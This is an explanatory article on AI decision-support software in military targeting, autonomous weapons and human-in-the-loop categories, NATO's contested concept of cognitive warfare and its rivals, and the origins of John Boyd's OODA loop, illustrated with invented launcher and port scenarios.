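# Cognitive Warfare, the OODA Loop and the Human Role in AI-Assisted Military Decisions

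## How do armed forces make decisions, and where does AI enter?

Military decision-making means finding out what is happening in a conflict, choosing what to do about it and getting forces to do it. Armed forces organise this work through command and control, which is the authority commanders hold over their forces and the process by which they exercise it. Computers have supported parts of this process for decades. Machine-learning software, which learns patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by programmers, now supports many more parts. It finds vehicles in drone video, translates intercepted calls and ranks possible plans.

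The OODA loop, US Air Force officer John Boyd's model of decision-making, is a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In human-machine teaming, people and AI systems share a task and adjust to each other's work. Cognitive warfare is the attempt to gain an advantage by affecting how people, and the machines they rely on, perceive, reason and decide. The three are connected because each side in a war tries to make good decisions with whatever people and machines it has, while trying to disrupt its opponents' decisions.

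### A possible missile launcher

An invented example illustrates how armed forces usually make such a decision. A surveillance drone films a long, eight-wheeled vehicle under trees beside a farm, and software analysing the video marks it as a possible missile launcher. It might instead be a timber lorry or a plywood decoy. If it is a launcher, it may fire or drive off within the hour.

The headquarters that receives the report already has a process for targeting, which means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides this process into a cycle of six phases. First, the commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff then develop and rank targets, work out which weapons or other means could affect them, and put a list to the commander, who approves it and assigns forces. In the fifth phase, units plan and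 carry out their missions, and in the sixth, staff assess the results, which inform the next cycle. A launcher whose position the staff knew yesterday would go through the whole cycle as a planned target. The one beside the farm appeared unexpectedly, so it goes through dynamic targeting, a faster procedure within the fifth phase whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, an analyst decides whether the detection deserves a closer look. The analyst may instead match the vehicle to a target already on the list, hand it to the slower planned process, keep watching, or drop it. If it deserves a closer look, operators turn more sensors on it to fix its identity and exact position. At this stage, the staff must make a positive identification, which means judging what the object is from its observed characteristics, and estimate how long it will stay within reach.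 Suppose that a radar image and an intercepted radio call both suggest that the vehicle is a launcher, and that the crew appears to be about forty minutes from leaving. A sensor then tracks the vehicle. If the vehicle slips out of view, the operators have to fix it again and perhaps find it again.

Most of the decisions happen in the target step. Operations staff check the vehicle against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, against whom and with what means a force may fight. These orders can forbid actions that the law allows. One ally noted in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) that a place may be on the no-strike list for policy reasons, so hitting it would not always break the law.

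The staff also bring the commander courses of action. The *Dictionary of US Military Terms for Joint Usage* (1950) described a course of action as "a possible plan open to an individual or commander" for accomplishing a mission. In this case, an aircraft could fire a missile at once, or wait and strike the vehicle on the road after it leaves the farm, at the risk of losing it. Electronic warfare units could jam the crew's radio link, or the headquarters could keep watching. Each option that uses explosives comes with an estimate of the harm to people and buildings nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow any number alone to determine whether to authorise a strike, and cases that exceed a set threshold go up to the secretary of defense or the president.

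Who "the commander" is depends on how the force has arranged its command and control. The Joint Chiefs advise giving authority over fleeting targets to whichever headquarters has the best information and a direct line to the crew that will shoot, and deciding as much as possible in advance. This saves minutes, but it also means that a fairly junior headquarters may weigh the farm against the launcher, so the senior commander has to state beforehand how much risk is acceptable. The acceptable risk can be higher when striking a weapon of mass destruction in a major war than in a limited operation.

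If the commander decides to strike, the order goes to the aircrew, who keep checking the identification until they fire. Someone then assesses the damage. But the case can end without a strike at several points. A sharper image may show that the trailer is carrying logs. Or the identification may hold, but the commander waits because a family is loading a car ten metres away.

### Three duties in attack

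International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, binds whoever plans or decides on the strike. Under the duty of distinction, they must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Under the duty of proportionality, they must refrain from any attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under the duty of precautions, they must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify the target. The descriptions of the first two duties follow *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Queguiner treats Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to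 the Geneva Conventions, as the primary source for the third.

A real launcher is an easy case for distinction because enemy weapons are military objectives by their nature. A civilian lorry the enemy is using to carry missiles is harder, because it is a military objective only during that use, and a camera may not show when the use has ended. The ICRC argues from cases like this that people, not machines, must judge whether an attack is lawful, although machines may carry out technical tasks that inform the judgement.

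### Where the software comes in

AI can contribute to nearly every step in the launcher case. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) maps this support onto Boyd's loop. In the observe and orient stages, software sifts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation. In the decide stage, it generates and ranks courses of action. The paper's examples include MetaConstellation, a platform sold by the US company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media and, according to the company, alerts operators when the data meet a condition they have set. Another firm, Primer, markets software that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and reduces it to a few bullet points. Such tools could bring the radar image and the radio call in the launcher case to the analyst together, already matched to one spot on the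 map.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) lists reported or likely uses of AI later in the cycle, including nominating and tracking targets, choosing munitions, estimating harm to civilians and assessing damage. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thought that AI's help in setting a campaign's overall goals was still more an aspiration than a fact in 2025.

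Such software is now ordinary equipment. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' reports. In March 2026 the US deputy secretary of defense made the Maven Smart System, which supports intelligence and targeting, a programme of record. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe both systems in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

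### Advice or weapon

All of these are decision-support systems, meaning software that analyses information or recommends options, which a person may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not have to contain AI. The ICRC counts mines as a crude example, because the victim's weight or movement sets them off.

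The program that flagged the vehicle beside the farm could be used in an autonomous weapon or in a system that supports people who choose targets. Its output, a label and perhaps a score, could appear on an analyst's screen or go to the guidance system of an armed drone, which would then attack. The ICRC made a similar point in an earlier paper on machine learning, observing that software for automatic target recognition could support human decisions or form the basis of future autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish between a direct and an indirect path to harm. A false identification by an autonomous weapon leads to an attack unless something prevents it, whereas a false identification on a screen does harm only if a person believes it and acts.

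Suppose a region holds 10 launchers and 9,990 other large vehicles, and the software flags 90% of the launchers but also 1% of the other vehicles. It will flag 9 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so roughly one flag in twelve is correct. This may still be a great help to an analyst, who now has about 109 vehicles to examine instead of 10,000. But if a weapon strikes whatever the software flags, about eleven strikes in twelve will hit the wrong vehicle.

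Autonomous weapons also change when the legal assessment is made. A commander using decision support assesses a specific vehicle in its current surroundings, though from information that software has filtered. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which vehicle will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore holds that the user must assess every possible strike in advance, for the entire area and time in which the weapon is active. It considers this feasible only under tight limits on targets and surroundings.

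The same machine can support an operator's decision or engage targets on its own, depending on the mode it is switched to. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently.

Bondar and Mande want the term "autonomous weapon" to also cover command software that can select targets and direct force without further human intervention. They argue that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the program that assigns drones to targets. The ICRC's paper leaves decision support out of its scope. Under either position, a system that needs a person's approval for every strike would remain decision support. The two would differ over software that tasks a hundred drones by itself. Bondar and Mande seem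 to have the stronger position there, because a farm chosen as a target is in the same danger whether the program that selects it runs in the munition or on a server.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of decision and action. A person is in the loop when each action needs their approval, on the loop when they can watch and stop the action, and out of the loop when they do neither. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons in much the same way.

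The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classes certain "fire and forget" guided missiles as weapons with a human in the loop. The crew chooses the launcher and the target, and the missile steers itself to that target. The close-in weapon systems that defend warships against incoming missiles have a human on the loop. They can select targets and fire by themselves while an operator supervises and can cancel or suspend the attack. They still count as autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon's definition, quoted in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them.

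The usual example of a weapon that leaves the person out of the loop is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it detects something to attack. It has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's 2026 analysis *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In the launcher case, a similar weapon would carry a profile of launchers instead of radar signals, and nobody at headquarters would see the farm before the strike.

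The same analysis shows how much the label depends on the user's choices. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. Outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement a force has used. Some analysts concluded that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this. Russia's V2U drone, in action since February 2025, can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator. However, Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on board a drone, and that Russia has come closest.

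### The launcher crew's side

If the eight-wheeled vehicle is a launcher, its crew has reason to interfere with every step. They can set out plywood copies for the drone to find, imitate another unit's radio traffic, or jam the link that lets the operators track them. The first version of the Pentagon's directive, issued in 2012, listed jamming, spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) and decoys among the causes of unintended attacks, along with human error and faulty code, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

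Those measures act on sensors and software, but they also affect the people who use them. A plywood launcher may cause the attacker to waste one missile. After twenty such decoys, analysts may distrust the software and dismiss its next flag even though the target is real.

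## What is cognitive warfare, and how does it differ from propaganda?

An army that sets out plywood launchers until enemy analysts distrust their own software is using an old kind of deception. Many writers in and around NATO would also call this cognitive warfare, because it changes how the analysts judge the next report. They apply the same term to forged videos, online rumours, research on the brain and sometimes bombing, and they disagree about its limits. The most workable definition is probably a broad one that covers any attempt to gain advantage by affecting people's thinking or the machines they rely on.

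Propaganda is organised communication meant to win people over to a cause or get them to act in a certain way. Cognitive warfare can use propaganda to change what people think about a subject, but it can also interfere with how people and their software process information in general. Suppose an ally's tanks are due at a port, and an adversary wants the dockers to refuse to unload them. A propagandist would put up posters, or post online, saying that the tanks will bring war to the town. The planner of a cognitive campaign might do the same, but might also spread so many contradictory reports about the cargo that the dockers stop believing the port authority about anything. The planner could also send alarming messages at the end of the night shift, when people are tired, and feed false arrival times to the program that schedules the cranes.

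### How NATO took up the term

The term "cognitive warfare" is older than NATO's interest in it. Dick's *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, a review that started from more than 300 references, traces it to Arden Dahl's *Command Dysfunction* (1996). Bazalgette and Janin's *Cognitive warfare* (2025) credits the first use to Vincent Stewart, who headed the US Defense Intelligence Agency, in 2017, and notes that he gave no specific definition. Dahl's use came earlier, though the term's current use may date from 2017. Dick also found that 94% of the scholarly literature has appeared since 2021, so most of it came after NATO had taken up the subject.

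NATO's work on cognitive warfare began at the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that prepares the alliance's future forces. In early 2020 Hervé Le Guyader, of the École Nationale Supérieure de Cognitique in Bordeaux, recommended in an essay for ACT that NATO make the human mind its next domain of operations. Le Guyader and August Cole then developed the idea in a piece of fiction in which a professor explains it to a general.

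A longer study by François du Cluzel, a retired French lieutenant colonel at the Hub, followed in the same year (du Cluzel, 2020). It drew on discussions in the Hub's forums, and a disclaimer warns readers not to quote it as an official position of ACT or its members. In this account, information warfare tries to control the flow of information, whereas cognitive warfare tries to damage people's capacity to know things. It differs from propaganda because people used to receive propaganda passively, but now they help to produce and spread it, mostly without meaning to. For example, a docker might unwittingly help an adversary by forwarding a forged cargo list to forty colleagues. People also passed on rumours in earlier wars, so the difference seems to be one of degree, though a large one.

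The first NATO scientific meeting on cognitive warfare took place in Bordeaux on 21 June 2021. General Eric Autellet, then France's deputy chief of defence, said in the proceedings that the concept had yet to be defined, although the same volume, *Cognitive Warfare* (Claverie, Prébot and colleagues, 2022), contains at least two definitions.

NATO's Science and Technology Organization made cognitive warfare a strategic research challenge in 2022, building on the work of a specialist team, HFM-ST-356, with members from Allied Command Transformation (ACT) and seven allied countries. ACT also worked on a Cognitive Warfare Concept, to which more than 20 member nations contributed directly, according to its *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024). The fullest public account of the research is NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a report that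 the alliance's Chief Scientist published in 2025. It counts 20 research activities, of which only six are open to the public, and carries a notice that it does not state NATO's official position.

### What the definitions include

Definitions of cognitive warfare differ in whether they name particular means, whom they count as targets, and whether they cover machines. The opening statement of the Bordeaux proceedings describes a convergence of "cyber-psychology", cyber-influence and the use of neuroscience as a weapon, all meant to alter the decisions of soldiers, politicians and other decision-makers. Bernard Claverie, a cognitive scientist and founder of the Bordeaux school, wrote a chapter with du Cluzel that defines cognitive warfare by its use of cyber tools. The specialist team settled on "exploiting facets of cognition to disrupt, undermine, influence, or modify human decision-making".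 NATO Allied Command Transformation's (ACT) *Cognitive Warfare* (2023) describes it as activities that affect attitudes and behaviour. Tanna Krewson, the architect of ACT's concept, gives one of the widest definitions in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (2025).

| Definition | Means | Targets | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claverie and colleagues, opening statement | Cyber-psychology, neuroscience, cyber-influence | Soldiers, politicians, other decision-makers | Included |
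| Claverie and du Cluzel, chapter | Cyber tools | Individuals, armies, whole populations | Not included |
| Specialist team, as quoted by NATO | Not specified | Human decision-making | Not included |
| NATO Allied Command Transformation, May 2023 | Activities coordinated with other instruments of power | Individuals, groups, populations | Not mentioned |
| NATO, Chief Scientist's report | Any means | Soldiers and civilians | Included in the explanation, absent from the formal wording |
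| Krewson | Any means, in any domain | Soldiers and civilians | Included |

The definitions have changed mainly by shifting their focus from means to effects. Claverie and du Cluzel mention cyber tools in their definition, but they write that the objective does not depend on the technology used to reach it. They treat the effect on thinking as the purpose of the action rather than a by-product. The later definitions don't mention tools.

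Whether cognitive warfare includes attacks on machines remains unsettled. The word "cognition" fits a port's crane-scheduling program only loosely, but there is a practical reason to include it. An adversary who corrupts the program changes what the port does without persuading anyone, and the people who trust its output will act on the error.

NATO Allied Command Transformation has since changed its definition. On a later, undated page, it calls cognitive warfare "the fight itself", a contest for cognitive superiority made up of military and non-military activities that gain, maintain and protect an advantage. Cognitive superiority, one of five goals in NATO's 2021 Warfighting Capstone Concept, means understanding the operating environment and potential adversaries well, relative to the alliance's own capabilities and objectives. Together, these definitions imply that a headquarters takes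 part in cognitive warfare when it trains better intelligence analysts, even if it attacks nobody.

Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026) defends the newer wording, arguing that cognitive warfare is neither something a state does nor a new name for propaganda. *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, from the newsletter 360isr, responds that operating a radar jammer is conducting electronic warfare, so running a psychological operation that disrupts an enemy's decisions is conducting cognitive warfare. This argument seems right, because a contest consists of what the contestants do, and a definition that names only the contest doesn't help readers decide which activities belong to it.

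### The House Model

The specialist team drew its framework as a house. Legal and ethical rules are the foundation, three sciences are the pillars, four broader areas of knowledge lie across the pillars, and the attacker's goal of changing human decisions is the roof.

The pillars are cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces reasoning and decisions; cognitive and behavioural science, which covers emotion, communication and trust; and social and cultural science, which covers the institutions and economic conditions that shape behaviour. The elements above them are technology, the adversary's methods (the "modus operandi"), the cognitive effects sought, and sense-making, or working out what is going on in an ambiguous situation.

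A team playing the attacker reads the house from the roof down. In the port example, the goal is for the dockers to refuse to unload the ship. They would have to see its arrival as a danger to them, so the attackers choose to distort the dockers' picture of the cargo. The attackers might spread stories about ammunition accidents for three weeks, then release a forged video on the day the ship docks. They need technology to make the video and find the dockers' accounts, and enough psychology and local history to know which stories the dockers will believe. Defenders read the house from the bottom up, starting with what makes dockers trust or distrust the port authority and ending with the decision they want to protect.

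The model is useful for dividing up research, and NATO has used it for that. It does not predict which methods produce which effects, so it is not a theory of how cognitive warfare works. It also cannot be used to determine whether a particular campaign counts as cognitive warfare, because an advertising agency could use the same seven areas to sell products.

### Five differences from existing operations

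NATO already had names for military efforts to influence perceptions. Psychological operations are planned communications meant to influence the attitudes and behaviour of approved audiences. Information operations is the staff function that advises on and coordinates military information activities. NATO's Chief Scientist describes information operations as one of several tools of cognitive warfare and lists five ways cognitive warfare differs from psychological operations, information operations, strategic communications and cyber operations.

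Cognitive warfare aims to change behaviour by any means, and those who wage it may not know what the new behaviour will be. It need not have a specific audience or objective, and it is not solely military or tied to a mission. Its designers often want to create chaos and complexity below the threshold of armed conflict. It combines many actions or forms of interference into a "cognitive battlespace" to manipulate adversaries.

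Most of this list contrasts cognitive warfare with NATO's own rules. A NATO psychological operation needs an approved audience and a military purpose, but a hostile government's propaganda ministry has never needed either. Such ministries have long addressed whole populations in peacetime, sometimes only to confuse them. The list therefore shows why NATO's existing categories do not describe what its adversaries do, but it is much weaker evidence that those activities differ from propaganda.

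The list also conflicts somewhat with NATO's other statements. ACT calls the activities deliberate and synchronised, and a 2022 NATO research workshop in Norway described them as bringing behaviour into line with an adversary's political, social, economic or military objectives. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the statements is to say that a campaign can have a clear strategic purpose, such as weakening an alliance, even if its planners do not know what any particular reader will do. But this would mean that cognitive warfare does have objectives.

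### Why cognition is not a separate domain

NATO recognises five domains of operations (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace) and does not count cognition as a sixth. The Chief Scientist's report treats cognition as a dimension that activities in every domain affect, and ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by design* reported in 2026 that the proposal to make cognition a sixth domain was still under debate.

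Le Guyader and du Cluzel had both asked for a "Human Domain" because they considered a cognitive domain too narrow. The human domain would also cover leadership, organisations, culture and the civilian population of a theatre of war. Du Cluzel hoped that declaring a new domain would alert the allies that had not noticed the change in warfare and prompt NATO to develop doctrine and capabilities for it.

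Part of the difficulty is that "domain" had no settled definition. Le Guyader could hardly find one in some fifty NATO doctrine documents and borrowed one from elsewhere, which defines a domain as a space where forces can manoeuvre to create effects. By that definition, the case for a sixth domain looks weak. Du Cluzel himself argued that forces act in the existing five domains to affect people, which suggests that the human mind is where all five have their effects rather than another place to send forces.

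### Reflexive control and cognitive domain operations

NATO writers often present cognitive warfare as something Russia and China do already. Neither country's ideas match the NATO definitions closely.

Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematical psychologist, developed the theory of reflexive control in the 1960s by studying how opponents reason about each other's reasoning. A commander using reflexive control gives an opponent selected information so that the opponent, reasoning as usual, makes the decision the commander wants. Du Cluzel adds that the information can be true or false, that it has to suit the target's logic, culture and emotions, and that the target should regard the decision as their own.

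Suppose a commander wants the enemy's reserve to move north. The commander's staff believe that the enemy general fears an attack from the north and trusts aerial photographs more than agents' reports. So the commander has engineers build a real bridge in the north, where aircraft will photograph it, and lets an agent "reveal" a plan to attack in the south. The general dismisses the agent, believes the photographs and sends the reserve north, having drawn the conclusion unprompted from a bridge that really exists.

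Reflexive control is more specific than most of what NATO calls cognitive warfare. It requires a chosen target and a chosen decision, while cognitive warfare as the Chief Scientist's report describes it can have both but doesn't need them. Du Cluzel places all Russian cognitive warfare under reflexive control, which probably applies the theory too broadly. Flooding a public with contradictory stories may make people hesitate, but it does not steer them to a particular choice. Some Russian writing does consider targets other than commanders, however. Du Cluzel quotes Vladimir Karyakin, who wrote in 2012 that information networks and advances in psychology had made it possible to reshape the consciousness of entire peoples.

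Chinese writing on cognitive domain operations covers a wider field. According to du Cluzel, Chinese writers describe the cognitive domain as a battlefield for ideological penetration, destroying the morale and cohesion of troops, and building up or breaking down their ability to operate. The targets range from public opinion in peacetime to command decisions in war. Chinese authors list six technologies, divided into those that affect a person's ability to think and function and those that act on underlying emotions, willpower and beliefs. He Fuchu, a Chinese military scientist, expected warfare to expand from the physical and information domains into consciousness, with the brain as a new combat space.

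Much of this concerns China's own soldiers. Strategists of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) worry that the speed of future operations will overwhelm their commanders, which has increased their interest in AI, brain science and human enhancement. NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) mentions a Chinese sensor bracelet that records soldiers' emotional changes and psychological states to judge whether they are fit to fight. ACT also describes the Chinese approach as the use of public opinion, psychological operations and legal influence. These correspond to the "three warfares" the PLA adopted in 2003, before the current writing on the cognitive domain.

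These descriptions of Chinese practice come from texts written to argue for a NATO response, and Dick notes that Western perspectives dominate the literature. So they are better evidence of what NATO fears than of how Chinese and Russian officers categorize their own field.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Dick sorts the literature into two camps. Minimalists treat cognitive warfare as part of information warfare or psychological operations. They tend to focus on states as attackers, soldiers as targets and cyberspace as the setting, and they usually require intent. Maximalists regard it as a field of its own. They include insurgents and terrorist groups among the attackers and civilians among the targets, and they allow for physical force. In their view, cognitive warfare could occur without explicit intent.

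Some definitions are narrow in one respect and broad in another. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* starts from one that limits the means to tailored messages and nonviolent methods but includes the general population among the targets.

The best argument for a broad definition is that attackers combine methods. Krewson describes a campaign by insurgents aligned with Islamic State in Mozambique's Cabo Delgado province between 2019 and 2021. They spread faked footage and false claims of captured territory on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram to drive residents out of towns before attacking. They also assassinated local leaders, struck energy infrastructure and disrupted aid agencies' communications. The killings made the rumours believable. A definition restricted to messages would cover only part of this campaign, and a government organised around that definition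 might assign the rest to a different agency. Dick adds that a definition that does not list methods will not need rewriting when new technologies arrive.

Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) argue in *Cognitive Warfare* that the narrow view, which treats cognitive operations as a subset of information operations, also makes it harder to assess how attacker and defender interact or to tell when one has gained an advantage.

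The argument for a narrow definition is that a useful concept must exclude something. Armies bomb bridges partly to discourage the enemy, and parade tanks to impress neighbours. If physical force counts whenever it affects minds, most of war is cognitive warfare. ComplexDiscovery reports that academic critics describe ACT's concept as "conceptual stretching" because it is hard to distinguish from hybrid threats and information warfare, and hard for researchers to apply to cases.

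Dick prefers the broad view and defines cognitive warfare as state and non-state actors influencing or interrupting the thinking of civilians and soldiers, by physical or other means, "to achieve a strategic advantage". That last phrase brings intent back into the definition, although Dick argues that intent is secondary. It also improves the definition, because without it an artillery barrage that happens to terrify a nearby village would count as a cognitive attack on the village. The definition still allows enough means and targets to cover the whole Mozambican campaign, but it excludes accidental terror.

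### Is it a new name for old practices?

The newsletter 360isr argues that all war has always been cognitive, citing Clausewitz's definition of war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do our will. Writers for NATO concede much of this. The Chief Scientist's report quotes Sun Tzu on confusing the enemy, and Krewson agrees with sceptics that cognitive warfare is not new, but replies that the speed and reach of technology have changed, as has attackers' knowledge of human behaviour. In one future scenario, an attacker with access to smartwatch data waits until the wearer's heart rate shows stress before sending a message.

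James Giordano directs a centre on disruptive technology at the US National Defense University and has worked on NATO's studies since 2018. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, Giordano (2026) argues that cognitive warfare is more than "PSYOPS with better tools" because three fundamentals of military missions have changed. The targets now include trust networks, shared identities and the legitimacy of institutions, as well as platforms and messages. The contest is continuous and takes place below the threshold of armed conflict. Success now means durably changing how people perceive risks or how willing they are to support military action, rather than just getting a message through.

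Giordano also distinguishes three levels of attack, which can reinforce one another: the nervous system, the way people interpret events, and the cohesion of a society. AI contributes mainly by dividing populations into small segments, adjusting stories in real time, and producing synthetic experts and forged evidence.

The three changes are less new than Giordano suggests. During the Cold War, both sides broadcast to each other's populations for decades without open war between them, and both tried to weaken trust in the other's institutions. It is sensible to judge success by lasting changes in outlook, but doing so does not show that anyone has achieved them. The biological level would be a real departure from propaganda, because a drug or a device needs no message, but the evidence for it is thin. Du Cluzel wrote in 2020 that attackers were already directing a growing arsenal of "neuro-weapons"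 at military personnel, yet two years later he and Claverie described most of the imagined threats to soldiers' connected brains as science fiction.

The remaining differences are a large change in cost, speed and personal tailoring, and a new dependence on software that an adversary can corrupt. In the port, a few people can now write a different message for each of 800 dockers, see which ones work and revise the rest by the evening, which was never possible with printed leaflets. These differences seem to justify new defences, and perhaps a new term, but not the claim that a new kind of war has begun.

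### Can anyone measure its effects?

Krewson's leading example is the chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, on 21 August 2013. Russian media, diplomats and troll farms questioned whether the attack had happened as reported, and the United States, which had threatened to respond, accepted a deal brokered by Russia instead of striking. Krewson presents this as a deliberate campaign paralysing decision-making. But the British parliament voted against military action eight days after the attack, and Krewson acknowledges that earlier false claims about Iraqi weapons had left deep mistrust. The United States might well have hesitated even without the Russian campaign.

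The Taiwan case has a similar gap. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to state security, describe an AI system that recommended narratives to weaken the Democratic Progressive Party in the 2024 elections. The documents are good evidence of an attempt, but the party's candidate still won the presidency, and the documents don't show how many votes the system changed.

Estimating the campaign's effect properly requires a comparison group. Suppose 12% of dockers refuse to work at the targeted port and 9% refuse at a similar port that the campaign did not reach. The campaign may account for the difference of three percentage points, but an adversary would choose a port where people were already angry, so part of the difference probably existed beforehand. Giordano's standard of durable change is even harder to apply, because it requires following both groups for months while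 other events influence them.

Some theorists make the problem worse by making invisibility part of the concept. In *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare*, Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor (2026) argue that cognitive warfare attacks five structures that hold an institution together: its standards of truth, its ranking of values, its sense of who belongs, its trust in leaders and procedures, and its picture of the future. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, the target experiences the induced change as its own thinking and never realises that it is under attack. If so, a target that notices nothing may have been attacked successfully or not attacked at all. Korobeynikov and colleagues concede that their paper offers a way of thinking and not yet a measuring tool.

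Krewson reports a similar result from a 2023 NATO simulation. Most national representatives said their country needed to address cognitive warfare, but very few felt personally vulnerable to it. Krewson takes this as a sign that people underestimate their own vulnerability. That is plausible, but without an independent measure of vulnerability, we cannot tell who misjudged theirs.

Investigators can trace coordinated accounts, forged documents and payments even when a campaign's targets suspect nothing. Giordano therefore wants permanent teams of behavioural scientists, data specialists and intelligence officers to develop indicators and warnings, and NATO had a research group working on indicators for cyberspace in 2025. Such work could establish that a campaign is under way, but determining whether it changed anyone's mind would be a separate and harder task.

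### Public opinion as a battlefield

Some of the dockers may refuse to unload the tanks because they oppose the war. They may have reached that view years ago, and the adversary's posters may just coincide with it. A government that sees public opinion as a battlefield could be tempted to treat these dockers as victims or instruments of an enemy attack.

NATO's language gives some grounds for this worry. du Cluzel writes that cognitive warfare aims to make everyone a weapon. Krewson writes that NATO's key vulnerabilities lie in the openness of its societies, and asks what would happen if people rejected long-held national values because adversaries had changed prevailing views rather than because they genuinely disagreed. Krewson also points out that factual content can serve a hostile campaign. If true statements and sincere opinions can both be part of an attack, officials cannot identify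 an attack from what people say.

Krewson admits that the word "warfare" is somewhat misleading, since military strength alone cannot solve the problem. The reply to the charge that the concept is incompatible with democratic values is that operations reflect the culture of whoever conducts them, so democracies can develop strategies that fit their own norms. Krewson also wants governments to address the grievances that disinformation exploits and to engage with the full range of views in their societies, instead of relying on fact-checking. Giordano calls for stronger legal and ethical rules because the tools blur the lines between persuasion, manipulation and coercion. NATO's researchers describe their own studies as purely defensive, although the Chief Scientist, in the foreword to the same report, refers to the ability to conduct cognitive warfare as well as defend against it.

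These replies mostly concern what democracies may do to their adversaries. But the dockers need protection from their own government's mistakes, which the definition of cognitive warfare can make more or less likely. If officials look for effects, such as falling trust in the port authority, they will find them among people who have good reasons for distrust. Looking instead for hostile conduct, such as hidden foreign sponsorship, forged documents or networks of fake accounts, lets officials act against the campaign and leave the dockers' opinions alone.

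## What does the OODA loop say, and how well does it describe decisions?

Any plan to disrupt an opponent's decisions depends on some idea of how people decide. For many Western armed forces, that idea is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd developed between the mid-1970s and 1996. Boyd's own diagram is more complicated than the circle of four steps that briefings usually show. Its centre is orientation, the stage in which experience, culture and analysis give observations their meaning, and a practised person can go from there straight to action without an explicit decision. The model describes this kind of skilled behaviour fairly well. It is much weaker as a theory of who wins wars, because Boyd never tested it and the best-known evidence for it is poor. Many readers nonetheless take it to mean that the faster side wins.

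Boyd (1927–1997) was a fighter pilot and instructor who later influenced the design of the F-15 and F-16. After retiring from the US Air Force in 1975, he read widely in military history and science and presented his ideas in long briefings. He published almost nothing, so his ideas survive mostly in slides, one essay and recordings of his talks.

### Which text contains what

Sources date the loop to different years because Boyd used the phrase for about two decades before he defined it, and he never stopped revising his work. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), had seen 19 versions of that collection. Sources also disagree about the essay "Destruction and Creation", which INFORMS (2010), a society for operations research, dates to 1975 and Hammond dates to 3 September 1976. Hammond is probably right, since Slightly East of New (2010), a website devoted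 to Boyd's ideas, also lists it under September 1976.

| Text | Date | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| "A New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat" | Begun 1975, dated August 1976 | Acting inside an opponent's "time scales" |
| "Destruction and Creation" | September 1976 | Why people must keep rebuilding their mental models |
| "Patterns of Conflict" | First draft 1977, final version 1986 or 1987 | The four stages by name, and getting inside an opponent's loop |
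| "Organic Design for Command and Control" | First draft 1982, final version 1987 | Orientation shapes the other three stages |
| "The Essence of Winning and Losing" | Sketch June 1995, final version January 1996 | The full diagram |

"Destruction and Creation" is about knowledge in general. People want to act independently, so they need mental models that match the world. They test and refine a model, but eventually they notice things that do not fit. They then have to break the model into parts (analysis) and combine some of those parts with others into a new model (synthesis). Boyd later illustrated this with a snowmobile, which a person can imagine by combining skis, an outboard motor, a bicycle's handlebars and the treads of a toy tank.

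In the essay, Boyd supports this argument with three scientific results. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Heisenberg showed that nobody can know a particle's position and momentum exactly at the same time. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder in an isolated system does not decrease. Boyd concluded that nobody can determine the nature of a system from within it, and that trying to do so produces confusion. One example would be a headquarters that checks its plan only against its own reports.

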